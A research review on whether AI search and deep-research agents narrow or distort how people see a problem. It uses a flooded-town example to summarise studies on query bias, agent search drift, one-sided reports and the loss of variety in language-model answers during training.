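# Whether AI systems that gather information broadly can narrow or distort how people see a problem

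## How wide information gathering could narrow a person's view

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. Companies use them to run chatbots and, more recently, systems that search the web, read many more pages than a person would, and write up the findings as one answer with citations. People use these systems to compare products, research an illness, prepare a policy paper or start learning about an unfamiliar subject. A single answer can present half a dozen viewpoints.

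An AI system that reads widely could still narrow what a person considers. It chooses which pages to open, condenses what it finds, and puts the points in order under headings. The reader may assume the result is complete and stop looking. If thousands of people put the same question to the same system, they may all stop their search at the same point.

In some experiments, people with an AI system explored more than people without one, and in others they explored less. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

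### How the systems produce an answer

A plain chatbot answers from its training alone, without consulting any documents, so any viewpoints in its answer come from patterns in the training text. It builds the answer by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next and adding it. In a review of the research, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that this procedure itself favours common ideas over rare ones, because the model picks likely continuations over unlikely ones.

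*Retrieval* adds a search before the model writes its answer. A program looks up documents that match the question and gives the model passages from them to use. The order of these steps is usually fixed in advance.

A *research agent* runs the search itself. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into four parts. First, the agent plans its queries by splitting a large question into smaller ones. It may write them all at once, one after another so that each can build on the last result, or as a tree whose branches it can abandon. Second, it calls search engines and other tools and filters the results. Third, it keeps working notes, which it updates and prunes. Fourth, it writes a report that cites its sources. The agent can repeat this loop many times and decides when to stop.

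Each of those steps leaves something out. A person who searches the web by hand also leaves things out, but at least sees the titles of the pages they skip, whereas the reader of an agent's report sees only what the agent included.

### What narrows and what distorts

A *perspective* on a problem is a view of which facts, interests, causes and options are relevant to it. For example, a town's river floods every few winters, and the council has to decide what to do. An engineer sees a channel too small for the water and thinks of walls and dredging. A farmer upstream sees fields that shed rain too fast. An insurer sees houses in the wrong place, and a tenant in one of those houses wants to know who would pay for the move.

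An answer can cover many topics from a single perspective. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people with reviews by language models. The best combination of model and prompt touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but every model covered considerably fewer of the human perspectives. Similarly, an answer about the floods could mention farming, insurance and rents but treat them all as an engineer would.

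*Considered options* are the ones a person weighs before choosing. A town might have thirty options, of which a resident considers two. *Narrowing* is a fall in the number or variety of options or views that people consider, measured against a stated baseline. The definition includes variety because several options can be versions of the same idea, such as a wall built to five different heights. *Distortion* is a change in how much weight people give to options or views when the underlying evidence does not justify that change.

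The number of options in an answer does not show, by itself, whether somebody's view of the problem got worse. An answer can distort a reader's view without narrowing the list of options. If it lists every option but spends four paragraphs on the wall and half a line on buying out the riskiest houses, the reader may favour the wall even though the available studies rate the two about equally. The evidence can also justify a shorter list. If a survey of the riverbed shows that dredging would achieve nothing here, a good human adviser would leave it out too.

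### One person and ten people

Suppose ten residents each think of two ways to deal with the floods. Eight of them name a higher wall, two name dredging, and ten other ideas come up once each, making 12 different options. Each resident then asks the same AI system, which gives them all the same five options: the wall, dredging, and three that nobody in the group had thought of.

| | Options each person considers | Different options across the group |
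|---|---|---|
| Before the AI answer | 2 | 12 |
| Everyone swaps their own ideas for the AI list | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone adds the AI list to their own ideas | 5 to 7 | 15 |

If the residents adopt the list in place of their own ideas, *individual breadth*, the number of different options one person considers, more than doubles. *Collective diversity*, the number of different options the whole group considers, falls from 12 to five. Researchers call such a fall *homogenisation*. All ten residents could truthfully say that the AI had broadened their view, and none of them could notice that ten ideas had vanished from the town. In the bottom row, where residents keep their own ideas and add the list, the same list raises both numbers.

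*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that, in real groups, help from a shared AI agent improved individual work, but variety across the group declined as more people used the agent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case from a toy-design task, where 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with all of the human ideas.

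The opposite can also happen, with people staying different from one another while each person's own range shrinks. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had a language model choose between pairs of pages that each of 1,000 Facebook users already followed. A generic version of the model knew nothing about the user, while a personalised version had the user's age, gender, ten of their other pages and a short profile. Both leaned towards popular pages, but the personalised version kept people more distinct, leaning that way by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, against about a fifth for the generic one. However, it reduced the spread of topics within one person's choices by more (0.31 of a standard deviation against 0.21). These effects are modest, and they concern a model that chooses on someone's behalf, not a person who reads an answer and then decides.

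### Narrower than what?

The claim that AI narrows people's views is incomplete without a *baseline*, the thing the AI is compared with, because changing the baseline can reverse the result. The usual baselines are a person's unaided thought, a web search, a menu or feed, a human adviser, and the range of views in some population.

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, gave 28 people different ways to explore a stream of social-media content and counted the categories they reached. People reached an average of 4.1 categories with a chatbot that waited for them to type, and 7.4 with a system that started the conversation, described what their feed consisted of and offered a few directions to click on. They also explored more broadly with that system than with a passive feed or ordinary search. How broad AI looks therefore depends on which design researchers test and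 what they compare it with. Both researchers list email addresses at Xiaohongshu, a company that runs such feeds, and the 7.4 is for their own system, so other researchers need to replicate that figure in particular.

Allu and Kagan (2026) ran a larger experiment with a stricter comparison. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, they asked people in New York and New Jersey to pick an event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning real tickets to it. Participants used drop-down filters and a search box, an AI chat, or a hybrid. Every version used the same catalogue and returned the same list for the same query. Of the catalogue's three broad segments (music, sports, and arts and theatre), chat users searched an average of 1.10, hybrid users 1.62 and filter users 1.87. Chat users also sent more queries for things the catalogue did not contain.

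Everyone chose from the same stock, so the difference had to come from what people asked for. An empty chat box didn't show people what was available, as a menu would, so they typed what they already had in mind and got it back. Replacing an older model with two newer ones made no significant difference to any outcome. People who arrived with no particular event in mind valued their eventual choice about $16 less with chat than with filters, while people looking for something specific did equally well with either. Allu and Kagan note that their data cannot prove that broader searching caused the better choices, because looking at another segment takes one click with a menu but a new query in a chat. The study compared chat with a well-made menu, which nearly all real problems, including the flooded town's, lack.

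Whether a model appears to flatten people's choices can depend on what its picks are compared with. In a second study, with 348 participants and lists of 150 films, books or podcasts, Matz and colleagues compared the model's picks with random picks from the list and with participants' own choices. The personalised model's picks were less distinctive than the random ones but more distinctive than the participants' own. Comparing them only with random picks would have suggested flattening. Matz and colleagues treat the comparison with participants' own choices as more meaningful, and it is the one that bears on whether letting the model choose changes anything.

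*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model's coverage is measured against a set of human viewpoints, the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how those judges dealt with disagreement. If the town's reference list came from its engineering department, an answer that covered only engineering could score full marks. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) states clearly what it compared. It matched each AI-generated research idea with one randomly drawn human paper from the same research area, so that the two collections were the same size, and found the AI ideas 7.5% less broad. One can still dispute whether finished papers are the right match for raw ideas.

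### The case that AI widens views

Unaided thought is an easy standard to beat, because people can overlook many of their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The 62 who completed the task properly listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then saw a master list of 28 and ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant to them, of which 7.6 were missing from their own lists.

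The ticks alone would prove little, because people tend to tick boxes put in front of them. But the students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and on average they had missed four of the ten. Seventy-one per cent had overlooked at least one of their top five, and one in ten had failed to write down the objective they ranked first.

The same holds for options. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that when the full set of choices is not obvious, people identify fewer than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they overlook are on average as good as the ones they find. Organisations are no safer. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied 356 decisions by managers in the United States and Canada. In 37% of them the managers began with a ready-made idea and made no effort to find another. Organisations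 put 42% of those solutions fully to use, compared with 58% where managers set an objective first and left the search for solutions open. (Use is an imperfect stand-in for quality, since an organisation can faithfully carry out a bad plan.)

None of that research involved AI, but it describes a gap that a wide search could fill. A resident who has only thought about walls cannot look up an upstream storage scheme she has never heard of. One of Xie and Qi's interviewees said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of." An answer that draws on many sources can show people things they haven't heard of, which they may recognise at once as relevant.

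There is little direct evidence that this happens. Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, gave 29 people a dilemma about a company that had kept quiet about a product defect. Those who had to consult an AI system considered 2.30 distinct perspectives on average, and those who could not use one considered 0.87. A third group, who could choose whether to use AI, also averaged 0.87, though most of those who described what they did had not used it. The number of counterarguments people raised against their own position did not differ significantly between groups, and nearly everyone reached the same conclusion. Choi recruited the groups separately, and only nine people were in the one that had to use AI, so the study is more useful as a reason to run a proper experiment than as evidence.

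The business-school finding also may not carry over to AI, because the students wrote their own lists before they saw the master list, so they could only add to what they had, as in the bottom row of the table above. Someone who opens a chatbot before thinking about the problem has no list of their own to add to. The master list was also incomplete. The researchers compiled it carefully and consulted earlier students, but a few participants still had objectives that were not on it. People can also be prompted to think more widely without being given the answers. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people wrote longer lists when they were given category names, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important items were missing.

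### Where narrowing can enter

A resident of the flooded town who asks "How high should the flood wall be?" has already excluded every option except a wall. The system turns her question into searches, and the pages it opens limit what it can report. The model may also keep giving the same few suggestions, even if it is asked the same question fifty times. The way the answer is written matters too, because five options under the headings "Engineering" and "Other measures" make a different impression from the same five under "Keep the water out" and "Keep people out of its way".

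She reads the answer and may seriously consider all five options or only the first. Her neighbours do the same, perhaps with the same system. When they meet in the town hall and nine out of ten favour the wall, the council may count nine independent judgements even though all nine people relied on the same answer. The minutes and local news reports then go online and turn up in the next town's search.

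## How the question and the search decide which sources are read

The resident who asks how high the flood wall should be will mostly get pages about flood walls, even from an unbiased search engine, because pages about helping people move away from the river don't match the words in her question.

### The user's wording

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, argue that people search with words that reflect what they already believe, get the pages that best match those words, and so have little reason to change their minds. They tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total.

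In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and then wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated whether each search term leaned one way. Most didn't, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for coronavirus. People's beliefs correlated only weakly with the lean of their terms (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Most people who use leaning search terms apparently don't mean to, since only 8% of the second group said they had picked their words to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the result.

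Leung and Urminsky tested how a slanted search affects beliefs by randomly assigning participants to google one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then asking for their opinion. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. Afterwards they differed on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). The phrase alone could have swayed people, so the researchers also gave 251 participants different search terms about caffeine but showed them all the same results. Beliefs did not differ between the groups given different terms, which means that the pages had caused the effect.

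Another of the studies came closer to ordinary searching, since few people type anything as blunt as "Nuclear energy is bad". Participants named a food or drink, wrote their own search term, and entered it into what they took to be a new search engine. Whatever they typed, it showed the top ten Google results for that food or drink plus either "health benefits" or "health risks". People who saw the benefits pages afterwards thought the food was healthier than people who saw the risks pages did. Both groups found their results about equally useful and relevant, so they had no sense that half of the evidence was missing.

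The effect persisted when people read a chatbot's answer. Leung and Urminsky had 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, to one of two opposite search phrases. The answers explicitly acknowledged the opposing view, but the groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation. The gap was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy, but larger for crime rates.

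Leung and Urminsky then looked for remedies. Prompting people to account for how narrow their searches were had limited success. Changing the algorithm worked better, and people updated their beliefs more when the researchers' own search engine and chatbot returned broader results. Broader results might easily have had no such effect, because people can ignore unwelcome evidence even when they see it. The updated beliefs are not necessarily more accurate, however. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says the team still needs to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

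There is also evidence that searching can correct a belief even when the searcher sets out to confirm it. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, researchers gave people different goals for an online search about a piece of misinformation. Searching reduced false belief on average whatever the goal, and reduced it most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had a goal that favoured one conclusion. This is compatible with the earlier result because a goal constrains a search much less than a fixed phrase does, and if most pages on a topic debunk a claim, someone looking for support may find the debunking anyway. But the searches also left people feeling colder towards South Korea and towards Zainichi Koreans, the Korean community in Japan.

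Chat seems to make people's questions more one-sided. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, gave 115 people a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and had them search for information before writing a short essay. Some used a conventional search page and others used a chat system, with or without references. Every version drew on the same 47 documents per topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. Those who used chat asked more biased questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot set up to share the user's opinion increased this bias.

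The available documents were balanced, so the difference in questions came from how people used the chat. Similarly, ticket buyers in Allu and Kagan's study covered less of the catalogue by chat than by menu. However, Sharma and colleagues tested the first generation of chat-based search, in which the user writes every query. A research agent writes its own queries, so it could in principle compensate for a user's narrow question.

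### From the question to the queries

An agent that receives the flood-wall question could also search for "alternatives to flood walls", as a good human adviser probably would. But the freedom to widen a question also lets the agent interpret it in ways the user may never learn about.

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One prompt added a sentence asking for special attention to long-term growth potential, another added one asking for special attention to long-term resilience, and a third stated no priority. Each agent answered each prompt six times, producing 36 reports in all. Neither agent asked what the user meant by growth or resilience. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused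 on it, so the agents appeared to follow the instruction in most cases.

But growth can be judged in more than one way, and the agents used different criteria. In the four growth reports where the OpenAI agent named a stronger company, it weighed growth against risk or predictability and chose Microsoft each time. In the two where the Anthropic agent named one, it compared how fast the companies were growing and chose Alphabet. On resilience, all nine reports that named a stronger company named Microsoft, but the agents gave different reasons. The OpenAI agent cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, and the Anthropic agent cited its credit ratings.

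In four of the Anthropic agent's resilience runs, Sharma and Suchdev could trace the credit ratings from the search queries through the cited pages to the judgement. A user who wanted to know how each business would cope with a recession would have received evidence about whether it could repay its debts. Similarly, if the flooded town's council asked an agent to give special attention to "cost", the agent might search for the cost to the council this year or the cost to tenants over fifty years. Either report would appear to follow the instruction.

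The stated priority affected the search less than it affected the reports. Search wording differed detectably between prompts only for the Anthropic agent, and the sources did not differ detectably for either agent. The study used one task and six runs per prompt, so it could have missed smaller differences.

### How early finds steer later searches

The first results then shape the rest of the search. An agent opens a page in favour of the wall and uses terms from it in the next query. That query finds more pages in favour of the wall, and the agent may stop searching before it finds one against it.

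In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how far a search of this kind drifts from the available evidence. They begin with a *candidate pool*, a fixed set of documents that the agent could have read on a question. They score each document from −1 to +1, according to which side of a claim it supports and how strongly. They then compare the average score of the documents the agent actually read with the average for the whole pool.

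Suppose the pool on the flood wall holds ten documents, five that support building it (+1 each) and five that oppose it (−1 each), so the pool average is 0. An agent that reads three supporting documents and one opposing document gets an average of (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. An agent that reads one supporting document and three opposing ones gets −0.5. Each agent could describe every document it read faithfully and cite it correctly, yet one report would favor the wall and the other would oppose it. Checking the citations would not reveal the problem, because the reports don't cite the documents the agents missed.

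Xiao and colleagues tested whether the ranking of search results changes an agent's later searches. They used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, and replaced only its search tool, so that it searched a fixed set of documents for and against 36 debatable claims. They ran the agent in pairs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but supporting documents were ranked first in one and opposing documents in the other. By the fourth search, the two runs used different queries in 64% of pairs and had selected different sequences of documents in 75%.

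The ranking could produce different documents directly. It could not produce different queries directly, because the researchers stored the language model's replies so that identical inputs always gave identical outputs. The queries could only diverge because the agent had read different things. (A different query is not always a more one-sided one, so the figure shows that early reading steers the search, but not how often it steers it towards more of the same.)

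### What the ranking alone can do

The same group measured how much the order of results matters when nothing else changes. They took 200 questions from a collection of systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a medical question, with 3,169 candidate studies in total, or about 16 per question. Each study's score reflected whether it reported an increase or a decrease in a health outcome. Two language models searched each question's studies for four rounds, with the results in their original order, with supporting evidence first, or with opposing evidence first.

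Switching between the two sorted orders moved the average of the studies read by 0.24, on a scale from −1 to +1. With Open Deep Research and the debatable claims, the same switch moved the average by 0.58 after the agent's first two documents. In another set of 200 review questions, the shift was only about 0.04, so the effect depends heavily on the questions and on how researchers set up the test.

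These figures show the effect an extreme ranking can have, since no ordinary search engine sorts its results by which side they take. But a leaning query might produce a ranking fairly close to that. Someone who googles "Nuclear energy is bad" has more or less asked to see documents against nuclear energy first.

These experiments also had no human searchers. A person given the same ten documents might open only the top two, so without a comparison, the results can't show whether the ranking influences an agent more than the person it replaces.

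### Which pages the agent uses

A page that an agent opens may not influence its report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced how six research agents used the material they retrieved. The researchers split the pages into passages, grouped passages with similar content, ranked the groups by relevance to the question, and checked which groups each agent had used.

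The agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a search than from the early ones, even when the later pages were more relevant on average. Early searches tend to deal with the main question and later ones with details, which might explain some of the decline. But if an agent neglects later pages that are more relevant, a longer search adds less than the growing list of sources suggests.

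They also favoured content that many pages repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. All six systems showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 12 percentage points. For the flooded town, an agent could find forty passages about the wall and one about storing water upstream, judge them equally relevant, and leave out the storage.

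Zhan and colleagues' counting method may explain part of that gap. They counted a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so a group of forty passages had forty chances to qualify and a group of one had only one. Even an agent that picked passages at random would appear to prefer large groups. Preferring repeated content also isn't always a mistake. If forty engineers independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence, but forty news sites that copied one press release provide about as much evidence as the release alone.

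The 100 test questions are also unusual. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 because two other agents had done especially badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The percentages therefore don't apply to everyday questions.

### When the agent stops

Someone who reads an agent's report has to trust that the agent stopped searching at a sensible point. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors found in step-by-step records of agents at work. One is premature stopping, where the agent answers before it has collected the evidence the task requires. Another is skimming, where it relies on the short extracts on a results page and never opens the sources. The paper also describes agents that, when sources conflict, go with the one they found early or the most prominent one without checking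 the sources against each other.

Xiao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of when a search stops from the effect of which documents are chosen. For each of 200 review questions, either the agent or a random draw picked the documents, and the search ended either when the agent decided or after ten rounds. They tested two language models three times on each of the four combinations, for 4,800 runs in total. Agents that could decide when to stop did so after about five rounds on average.

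When the researchers repeated a question, the effect of letting the agent pick the documents was moderately consistent, scoring about 0.68 on a measure where 1 means perfect consistency. The effect of letting it decide when to stop scored only 0.10. The agent's choice of documents therefore seems to tilt the results for a given question in much the same direction each time, while the tilt from stopping early is mostly due to chance.

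Early stopping can still do harm that these experiments don't measure, because their scores record only whether a document is for or against a single claim. Two documents, one for the wall and one against it, would give a balanced average but leave the resident unaware that anyone had proposed anything else. A search can settle the balance on a common option long before it finds a rare one.

### Correcting for what the agent did not read

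If researchers know how likely the agent was to pick each document, they can partly correct for the bias in its selection. Xiao and colleagues' method gives less weight to documents the agent was more likely to pick, just as a pollster who reached too many pensioners would give each pensioner's answer less weight.

It begins with a prediction. Before the search, a statistical model predicts a score for every document in the pool from what is already known about it, and the average of those predictions serves as a first estimate. Then, for each document the agent reads, the method takes the difference between the actual score and the predicted score and divides it by the chance that the agent would pick that document. Surprising picks therefore count for more. It also divides by the chance that the search would last that long, because later rounds are missing from the runs that stopped early.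 In symbols:

corrected average = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(actual − predicted) / (N × p × s)]

K is the largest number of rounds allowed, N is the number of documents in the pool, p is the chance of picking that document, and s is the chance of reaching that round.

In the flood-wall example, suppose the model predicts 0 for every document and the search always lasts four rounds, so s is 1. The agent leans towards the wall, so in each round it has a 15% chance of picking any given supporting document and a 5% chance of picking any given opposing one. It can pick the same document again. A supporting document contributes 1 / (10 × 0.15), or about +0.67, and an opposing document contributes −1 / (10 × 0.05), or −2. The contributions of three supporting documents and one opposing document add up to 0, the correct value for the pool, whereas the plain average was +0.5.

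The method is right on average over many searches but can be badly wrong about one short search. About one time in five, the same agent would happen to read two documents from each side. The plain average would then be correct at 0, and the corrected one would be −0.67. Xiao and colleagues therefore move the result part of the way back towards the original prediction. On the review questions, this meant keeping a little over half of the correction.

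On the 200 review questions, this modestly cut the average error, from 0.174 to 0.158, and cut the shift between the two sorted rankings from 0.24 to 0.15. The improvement looked much larger with Open Deep Research. After two documents, the average error fell from 0.57 to 0.23, and the share of estimates that pointed the wrong way or were wrongly neutral fell from 49% to 31%.

Most of that second improvement, however, came from the prediction. The prediction alone, made before the agent had read anything, had an error of 0.24 and pointed the wrong way 33% of the time. In a longer test of up to ten rounds, the corrected estimate disagreed with the pool's direction 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the plain average. Its average error in that test was smaller than the plain average's, but a cruder method, which moved the plain average towards the typical answer on other questions, had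 a smaller error still.

The method also needs information that hardly anyone outside a laboratory has. Someone must set the pool of documents in advance and record the agent's chance of picking each one. The open web has no complete list of what the agent could have read. If the agent has no chance of reaching some documents, the method can give only a range. When 30% of the pool is out of reach, that range is 0.6 wide, because those documents might all support the claim or all oppose it.

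The pool average shows whether the agent's reading was representative of the pool, but it doesn't establish the true answer to the question. Xiao and colleagues give every document equal weight, so a trial with forty patients counts as much as one with ten thousand, although they note that the method could use other weights. Someone still has to judge whether the pool itself was good.

### How often reports come out one-sided

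Commercial products don't publish their selection probabilities, so outside auditors can examine only the reports. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several AI search products and research agents 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on contested issues. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards the position the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

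| Research agent | Sources per report | Statements per report | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18 | 142 | 54.7% |
| You.com Deep Research | 57 | 53 | 63.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 8 | 30 | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33 | 24 | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 4 | 37 | 94.8% |

The number of sources an agent lists is a poor guide to how balanced its answers are. You.com's agent listed about seven times as many sources as Perplexity's and was one-sided just as often. But more research did seem to help when comparing products from the same company. GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 69.7% of the questions with ordinary web search and 54.7% in its research mode, and Perplexity's rate fell from over 83% to 63.1%.

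Many of the questions already favored one answer. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which assumes that it can't. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5's research mode answered two questions, one from each side of a debate, and gave a one-sided answer agreeing with each. So an agent that writes its own queries doesn't reliably correct for a slanted question.

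The figures date from 27 August 2025. AI companies have released newer models since then, and the rates may be quite different now.

The audit's definition of a one-sided answer takes no account of how strong the evidence is, so an accurate answer can score badly. If a riverbed survey has ruled out dredging and a resident asks, "Why won't dredging stop the floods?", an answer that gives only the reasons why it won't is accurate, but the audit would mark it as one-sided. An agent that added weak arguments for dredging would get a better score, even though its answer would leave the resident less well informed.

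One defence of the audit is that an answer can pass without giving both sides equal space. A single sentence about why some residents still want dredging would be enough. ProCon also picks issues on which people disagree, often about values. A riverbed survey can't settle, for example, how much a town should spend to keep a few families in their homes. An answer to such a question that includes nothing from one side leaves out something the reader needs.

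But the bar is also so low that a report with 141 statements for the wall and one against would pass. A report with 142 statements has many more chances to include one stray objection than a report with 24, which may help explain why GPT-5 did best. The percentages therefore can't serve as rates of distortion, or even as an upper limit on them, because some answers that failed were fair and some that passed may not have been. To identify the unfair answers, an auditor would have to compare each one with the balance of the evidence, as Xiao and colleagues do with their pools. If the pool average is +0.9, a fair answer should lean in the same direction.

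### Asking the same question again

Readers can't tell from one search what it missed, but they can run it again and compare the results. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) gave the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same request three times each. The request was for research articles on one technique for prompting language models, with a section on its uses in the life sciences.

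The reference lists changed a great deal from run to run. Romanov and Niederer measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of papers on both by the number of different papers across the two. The average overlap was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. The nine reports cited 157 different papers, and only three appeared in all nine. About 87% of the papers appeared in reports from only one of the three products.

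Each report was a small sample of the literature, but little in it showed this. In this case, repeating the search and combining the results is an easy remedy, since three runs together found roughly twice as many papers as a single run. But this was one loosely worded request on a subject with plenty of papers, and a narrower question might lead every run to the same few sources.

The agents in Sharma and Suchdev's study differed widely in how much their sources overlapped between reports. Two reports by the OpenAI agent shared 44% of their sources on average, and 94% of its citations were to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. Two reports by the Anthropic agent shared 5%. The Anthropic agent cited about 35 sources per report, compared with seven for the OpenAI agent. It wrote its reports from search results without opening the pages.

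The Anthropic agent's reports drew on different sources, but every report that named a more resilient company chose the same one and gave credit ratings as the reason. If ten residents each ran their own search with an agent like that, they would come to the town hall with very different reading lists, but they might all have looked at the problem in the same way.

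## How varied the answers of language models are

Agents that read different pages can still write much the same report, because the language model that writes up their findings makes some points far more often than others. The model's answers vary less than the text it learns from, which includes arguments about floods by engineers, farmers, insurers and tenants, because much of that variety disappears during training.

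### How training removes variety

Companies first train a language model to predict text. Suppose that 60% of the passages recommending a way to deal with floods suggest a wall, 30% suggest dredging and 10% suggest storing water upstream. A model that learned those shares exactly, and picked its words in proportion to them, would recommend storage in one answer out of ten. If a hundred residents each asked once, most would hear only about the wall, but some would hear about dredging and others about storage.

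Real systems lose some variety even at this stage. Many discard the least likely continuations before picking one, as we would expect from Sourati and colleagues' argument about common ideas. Learning from a limited sample can also narrow the output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models learned an invented language whose variety the researchers knew exactly. Some models that had seen very little text were more varied than the language, but most were less varied.

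Answers lose more variety when companies turn the text predictor into an assistant. They train it on example answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these judgements reward typical answers. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher score for overall helpfulness to the answer that was more probable according to a plain text-predicting model.

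Zhang and colleagues then worked out what happens to a model trained on such ratings. Among answers that are equally good, each answer's new share is proportional to:

(old share)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

α is the weight that raters give to typical wording, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, so training squares the shares. For the flood answers, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which works out at 78% for the wall, 20% for dredging and 2% for storage. If β is only a third of α, γ is 4 and storage comes up about once in 1,400 answers. No rater has to think storage is a bad idea for this to happen. A mild preference for familiar text is enough.

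Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which text-predicting model they used. However, the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity.

People can't rate every answer, so companies often train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict how people would rate them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally. But some drop in agreement is inevitable when the answers differ so little in quality.

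### The effect of the example answers

Ratings don't explain all of the loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They had the small, 7-billion-parameter versions generate 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows what share of the original text predictor's variety remained after each stage.

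| Version of Olmo 3 | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples that just two other models had written. It lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think version's 38% and climbed back to 62% after training on examples from a wider set of sources. It then lost much of the gain when it trained on pairs of answers marked better and worse. (A GPT model had judged some of those pairs, so human taste was not the only influence.)

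Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, kept 93% of the variety on average. But they were much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was error. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct answers only. In one set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the fall remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. In maths, 57% to 64% remained, and in tasks with strict formatting instructions, 83% did. One of the steepest falls, 78%, was for Think on questions about contested values, which have no list of correct answers to check against.

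Uniform answers can also make an error look well supported, because repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers from one model gave worse results than taking a single answer.

Training on other models' answers may also explain why different companies' models resemble one another. If two companies use examples from the same third model, both companies' models learn to answer like it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, and looked at open models saved at different stages of training. The open models shifted towards the answers other models give mostly during training on example answers. The causes are harder to identify for commercial models because companies don't publish their training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared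 data and text written by other models as possible causes, but say the exact causes are unclear.

### How alike the answers are

For the main experiment in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured this resemblance by having each model answer 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. They report detailed results for 25 models. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with related meanings got similar numbers. The researchers could then score how similar any two answers were, with 1 meaning identical.

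When one model answered the same question several times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models produced some version of "time is a river". Two models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though both were from the Qwen family.

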